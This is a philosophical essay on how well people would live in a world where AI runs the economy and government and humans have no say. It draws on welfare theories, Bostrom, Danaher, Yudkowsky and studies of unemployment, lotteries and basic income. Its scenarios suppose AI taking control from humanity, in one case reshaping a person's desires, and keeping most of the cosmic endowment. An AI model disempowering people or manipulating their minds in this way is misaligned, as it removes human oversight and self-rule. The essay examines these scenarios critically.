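Anna, a woman in this world, is 150 years old and in perfect health. She sees her friends every day and plays the violin. AI runs the economy, the courts and the laboratories, and nothing she or anyone else says will change how it runs them. Philosophers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about how well her life is going.

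### Three theories of welfare

According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse. Desire theories hold that your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, even if you never feel the benefit. Objective-list theories count some things as good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The lists differ but often include friendship, knowledge, achievement and self-rule.

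| Theory | Anna is content | Anna minds that humans have no say | AI removes her wish for a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Her life is very good | Worse only if minding makes her unhappy | Very good again |
| Desire theory | Very good | Worse, even on days when she doesn't think about it | Very good, unless the wish she lost still counts |
| Objective list | Good, but short of self-rule and perhaps achievement | The same shortage, plus a frustrated wish | The same shortage, and AI has tampered with her mind |

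The last column raises a problem for desire theories. If getting what you want were enough to live well, a ruler could improve his subjects' lives by training them to want very little. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them. On this view, Anna might be badly off without knowing it.

Objective-list theorists need to say what they mean by self-rule. Anna chooses her friends, her music and how she spends the day, so she has a lot of control over her own life, but she has no share in governing her society. Theorists who list only personal autonomy might conclude that she lacks nothing, unless they also count the kind master's power to interfere as a loss. Pettit considers that power domination.

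### The experience machine

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

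Some of this reluctance may just be a preference for the life people already have. In a study published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 87% when he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Many people evidently value contact with reality, but not above everything else.

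Anna has real friends and really plays the violin. But like the person in the tank, she does nothing that affects the wider world, so Nozick's point about wanting to do things partly applies to her. Life under Tegmark's protector god would be closer to life in the machine, because people would wrongly believe that they ran their own affairs.

### Why even leisure might lose its point

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort serves no practical purpose. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem. Bostrom's solution is a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation.

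He is more concerned about "deep redundancy", in which leisure loses much of its point too. Most pastimes are partly a means to something else. People jog partly to stay fit and study partly to learn things, but tiny robots might condition their muscles while they slept, and AI might edit new knowledge directly into their brains. Nobody would need to go shopping if an AI could predict what they would like best. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* describes the most troubling case, in which an AI nanny could raise children better than their parents could. Parents who insisted on doing it themselves would then always be doing their children some harm.

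This argument works better for shopping than for parenting. A child may benefit from having her own parent love and look after her, which no nanny could provide, however skilled. Similarly, someone who loves running would lose only one of her reasons to run.

Bostrom is optimistic anyway. The Independent reports that he offers "five rings of defence" against futility, each adding something to the one before:

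- Pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they associate it with drug addicts.
- Experience with rich content, such as enjoying great beauty or understanding a deep truth.
- Activity that is worthwhile in itself.
- Artificial purpose, which people create by setting themselves a goal and limiting how they may reach it. A golfer has to use a club, although it would be easier to carry the ball to the hole.
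- Purposes that come from other people and from shared culture.

In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom explains how other people could give someone a real purpose. Suppose Ben wants Anna herself to do something, and Anna cares about what Ben wants. An AI can't do it for her, because then Ben wouldn't get what he wants. This already happens at weddings, where the couple would be disappointed if a friend had an AI write his speech, however good it was. Traditions work the same way, since a community would not be keeping up a ritual if it had robots perform it.

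Scott Alexander finds some of this gimmicky. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a difference. The objection is fair when people invent a wish only to give someone a purpose. It is much weaker in the wedding case, because the couple would want their friend's own words even if nobody lacked purpose.

Bostrom also suggests that there are "quiet values" that people hardly notice now. While there are wars and diseases to deal with, it would be strange to worry much about honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. If those urgent problems were solved, such values might become good reasons for action.

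None of this provides what the philosopher Thaddeus Metz considers essential to a meaningful life, which is to be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom replies that people could orient themselves towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and asks why that would not be enough. Hammerton thinks this is plausible but complains that Bostrom neither defends it against rival theories nor explains how to weigh lost meaning against greater pleasure. The weights decide the matter. If achievement makes up a fifth of what is good in a life, and AI removes all of it but doubles everything else, the life becomes

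0.8 × 2 = 1.6

times as good. Someone who thinks that no amount of pleasure can make up for a life without achievement would reject the whole calculation.

### Games and achievement

The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that people who had everything they needed would spend their lives playing games. He defined playing a game as choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Danaher's *Automation and Utopia* (2019) defends a similar future. Danaher thinks work is bad for most people most of the time and that machines should take it over. But he also thinks automation threatens to block human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of benefits. His preferred solution is a "virtual utopia", where people pursue demanding activities in worlds that machines maintain.

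Suits wanted people to start designing the games of utopia now, but didn't say what they would be like. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher's blog, sets out Christopher Yorke's objection that a utopia of games is unintelligible unless we have a clear sense of the games. Yorke (2018) argues this at length in his doctoral thesis, saying that we cannot imagine a post-instrumental culture from where we are. But a medieval farmer could not have imagined a modern video game, and people still enjoy video games. Yorke's objection gives better support to the claim that we can't know a life of games would be ideal than to the claim that it would be bad.

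Danaher and Nyholm, in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, give four tests of how much someone has achieved. They ask how valuable the result is, how much the person contributed to it without relying on luck, how much it cost her in effort or stress, and how freely she took it on. Here is how three examples might fare:

| | Value of the result | Her contribution | Cost to her | Freely chosen |
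|---|---|---|---|---|
| She designs a bridge | High | Large | High | Partly, since she needs the salary |
| She helps to build a bridge that AI designed | High | Small | Moderate | Partly |
| She wins a chess tournament | Neutral | Large | High | Yes |

Games do well on every test of achievement except the value of the result. They could therefore preserve a lot of achievement, but not the kind that comes from curing a disease or feeding a family. They would also do little to stop machines from dominating people, which is another of Danaher's worries.

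Danaher and Nyholm begin their paper with Lee Sedol, a South Korean who won 18 world titles at the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat him 4–1. He retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one. But the four tests don't explain his despair very well. Beating another person at Go still took as much skill and effort as before, and the result was no less valuable. He had lost the chance to be the best player, human or machine, which matters a great deal to a champion but not to most players.

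Chess suggests that a game can thrive after machines have surpassed every human player. Computers have been better than the best humans for about 20 years, and by 2025 Chess.com had more than 200 million registered members. Alexander worries that other technologies could threaten sport more seriously. If scientists understood genes and training perfectly, they could calculate how much each weightlifter could lift next year, so there would be little reason to hold the contest. If athletes had robot bodies, the richest might simply buy the best one. Chess has not faced the problem of predictability, because even the best program can't predict which of two well-matched humans will win.

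Alexander's favourite idea in Bostrom's book is a zone where utopia is suspended. A climber who fell on Everest there would die, because no AI would rescue her. Two climbers on one rope would really need each other. But someone would have to decide what to do if a dying climber changed her mind and called for help.

### Living beside far greater minds

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky considers the Culture, a society in Iain Banks's science-fiction novels. Its people are rich, beautiful and healthy, and live for about 400 years. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run their ships and cities. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, so its citizens try to help less advanced civilisations.

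Yudkowsky thinks this won't work, because a Mind could do the same good works better and faster. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the witch without the four children who help him. Yudkowsky asks whether people wouldn't prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to "usurp the role of main character". He worries that greater minds would compete directly with humans, not that they might exist somewhere in the universe.

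He would let people increase their own intelligence, at a pace that suited them, before they decided what other minds to create. He also wants the first superintelligence to lack consciousness if possible, partly so that its makers would not be creating humanity's successor on their own authority. A steward without consciousness would not rival Anna for the role of main character, but it could still do everything better than she can. She would have nothing useful to do unless it deliberately left some problems to people.

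Readers also objected that, among billions of people, somebody would want to become as intelligent as possible at once, and would then overshadow everyone else just as a Mind would. Preventing this would mean limiting one person's growth to protect other people's pride. Yudkowsky's worry also depends on emotions that vary from person to person. Someone who already enjoys playing in an amateur orchestra, knowing that professionals play better, might not be bothered by the Minds.

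### Whether most people have any influence to lose

Some people who expect humanity to gradually lose influence doubt that the typical person would find this very bad. She has no control over booms and recessions, and if she left her job, someone similar would do it. Her vote hardly ever decides an election, she doesn't choose which technologies appear, and she has only a moderate effect on what her children believe. Yet most people in her position are reasonably happy, because they care much more about their families, friends and hobbies than about steering civilisation. If AI replaced the bankers, officials and engineers who now make the decisions, she would have about as little say as before, and might be far richer. Similarly, the descendants of European aristocrats have lost most of their ancestors' power, but they have modern medicine and often the family money.

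This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that people must shape history to live well, but it doesn't show that people would live well if everyone were powerless. A shop can easily survive losing any one customer, but it has to stock what customers want because it would close if it lost them all. Someone who never votes or complains still benefits, because shops and governments have to satisfy people like her. Today's powerless individuals are happy in societies that depend on people collectively, so their happiness is weak evidence about how people would live in a society that did not.

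Even one person's influence can be larger than it looks. Suppose ten million people vote in a close election, each vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding it, and the better party's policies are worth $100 to each of ten million citizens. The expected value of one more vote for that party is

(1 / 10⁷) × 10⁷ × $100 = $100

to the country as a whole. The chance of deciding the election is tiny, but the number of people who benefit is just as large. If AI ignored elections, the vote would be worth nothing.

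Anna doesn't need this protection, because her safety is part of the example. She may still lose something by not belonging to a people that governs itself. Many inhabitants of European colonies wanted independence even though each could expect little influence over the new state. Kwame Nkrumah's newspaper in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, had the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity". But colonial rulers were seldom benevolent, so opposition to them doesn't show how people would feel about a government that treated them very well.

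### Unemployment, retirement and sudden money

Although no society has existed in which people had complete security but no influence, researchers have studied people who lost their jobs or received money without working for it.

The best-known study of mass unemployment comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel investigated its 478 families in 1931 and 1932, using household records, diaries and observations of daily life. The villagers had much more free time but did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free. The researchers studied 100 families closely and judged 16 to be unbroken, 48 resigned, 11 in despair and 25 apathetic.

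This is alarming evidence of what losing work can do to a community, but the villagers were also poor. The unbroken families averaged about 34 schillings a month per adult, counting children as fractions of an adult, while the apathetic ones averaged about 19. The study can't separate the effects of idleness from those of hunger and worry. One difference between the men and the women suggests that purpose mattered. The men drifted through the day and often couldn't say what they had done, while the women, who still had households to run, kept a much firmer sense of time. In Anna's world, AI could do the housework too, which might remove that source of purpose.

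Retirement removes work without necessarily causing poverty. People in bad health often retire early, so simply comparing retired people with workers would be misleading. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov (2018) dealt with this by using the ages at which Americans became eligible for pensions, which encourage people to retire whether or not they are ill. They found that retirement improved life satisfaction within four years, and health later on. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2018) found a less welcome effect. Deaths among American men rise by about 2% immediately after they turn 62 and can first claim a Social Security pension. About a tenth of men retire at that point. If retirement caused all the extra deaths, these men's risk of dying rose by about

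2% / 10% = 20%

Social expectations matter too. In German survey data, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although they had no more work than before. Once retired, they were no longer failing to meet other people's expectations. People whom AI replaced might therefore be happier than today's unemployed, because nobody would expect them to work. But unlike most retired people today, a child born into Anna's world would have no career to look back on and would live in a country that humans no longer run.

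Lottery prizes come closer to a controlled experiment. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish players, who had won $277 million between them, 5 to 22 years after a major draw. They compared players within groups where chance alone determined the size of the prize, and found that $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, a million dollars would move a person from the 50th percentile of life satisfaction to about the 64th.

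The gain in life satisfaction lasted for over a decade, but the effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. Money may improve how people judge their lives more than how they feel, which is a reason to treat satisfaction and pleasure separately. But most winners kept working. Another study of Swedish lotteries found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1.1% of the prize, or $1,100 for a prize of $100,000. The results are therefore better evidence about having extra money than about having nothing useful to do.

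The OpenResearch cash trial was partly a response to the prospect of AI taking people's jobs. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promoted it because he thought some form of basic income might become necessary. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trial randomly assigned 1,000 Americans on low incomes to receive $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Recipients' household incomes averaged $29,000 a year, so the $1,000 payments added about 41%.

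In the results published in July 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group. Their stress and mental health improved, but only for the first year (Karoub, 2024, *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs*). The money had no effect on their self-reported physical health. These results are disappointing for anyone who hopes that cash alone will make people flourish. But recipients were still short of money and knew that the payments would end, while Anna has plenty of money for life. An AI that could cure diseases and provide free childcare would also remove many problems that $1,000 a month does not.

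Rich states where citizens have little political power are another possible comparison. The United Arab Emirates ranked 21st in the World Happiness Report for 2025, just ahead of Germany, Britain and the United States, which suggests that people can be satisfied without much say in government. But around nine in ten of the country's residents are foreigners, most of them there for work, and the state depends on their labour.

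### Humanity's share of the future

Some people would call the outcome a catastrophe even if everyone alive lived as well as Anna, because they would judge it by what becomes of the cosmic endowment as well as by the welfare of those who exist now.

Suppose Maya and Tom both expect AI to leave humanity a billionth of the endowment and keep the rest forever. If the endowment contains four billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, humanity will get four galaxies, or 50 stars for each of eight billion people. Maya cares about how life goes for people who are alive or will be born anyway, and she can hardly imagine a better result for them. Tom thinks that good lives make the universe better even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed, and humans could have filled a billion times as many galaxies with such lives.

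Tom's verdict depends on how value grows with resources. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much, humanity has kept only a billionth of what it could have had. But perhaps each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value, because the most important things come first. Starting from one star, the whole endowment would be 4 × 10²⁰ times as large and humanity's share would be 4 × 10¹¹ times as large. The part of the possible gain that humanity keeps is then

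log₁₀(4 × 10¹¹) / log₁₀(4 × 10²⁰) = 11.6 / 20.6 ≈ 56%

The same forecast is a near-total loss on one assumption and better than half of a perfect outcome on the other.

What the AIs do with everything else also matters. If they are conscious and live happy, interesting lives, Tom may think the other galaxies are being put to good use. If they turn the stars into machines that feel nothing, or if he values only human lives, he will think nearly everything has been wasted. Someone who believes humanity has a right to decide the future would object even if the AIs flourished, because they had taken that decision from people.

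These views lead to different choices now. Suppose a risky plan has a 99% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of securing the whole endowment for humanity. Maya would much rather have the comfortable, powerless future for certain. If Tom values resources in strict proportion, he should prefer the gamble, because its expected value is

0.01 / 10⁻⁹ = 10 million

times as high. Many people would see this as a reason to reject his way of counting.

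They might also disagree about whether to delay superintelligence for ten years to make it safer. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI could prevent most of these deaths, waiting could mean hundreds of millions of deaths. Maya would want to avoid these deaths, and would accept the delay only if it greatly improved the chances of people now alive. Tom would lose at most a few billionths of the endowment by waiting. Arena Magazine recalls Bostrom's earlier argument that each second of delay in colonising space means the loss of about 10²⁹ potential human lives. But this is a tiny fraction of the total, and Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise the number of good lives should care far more about safety than speed.
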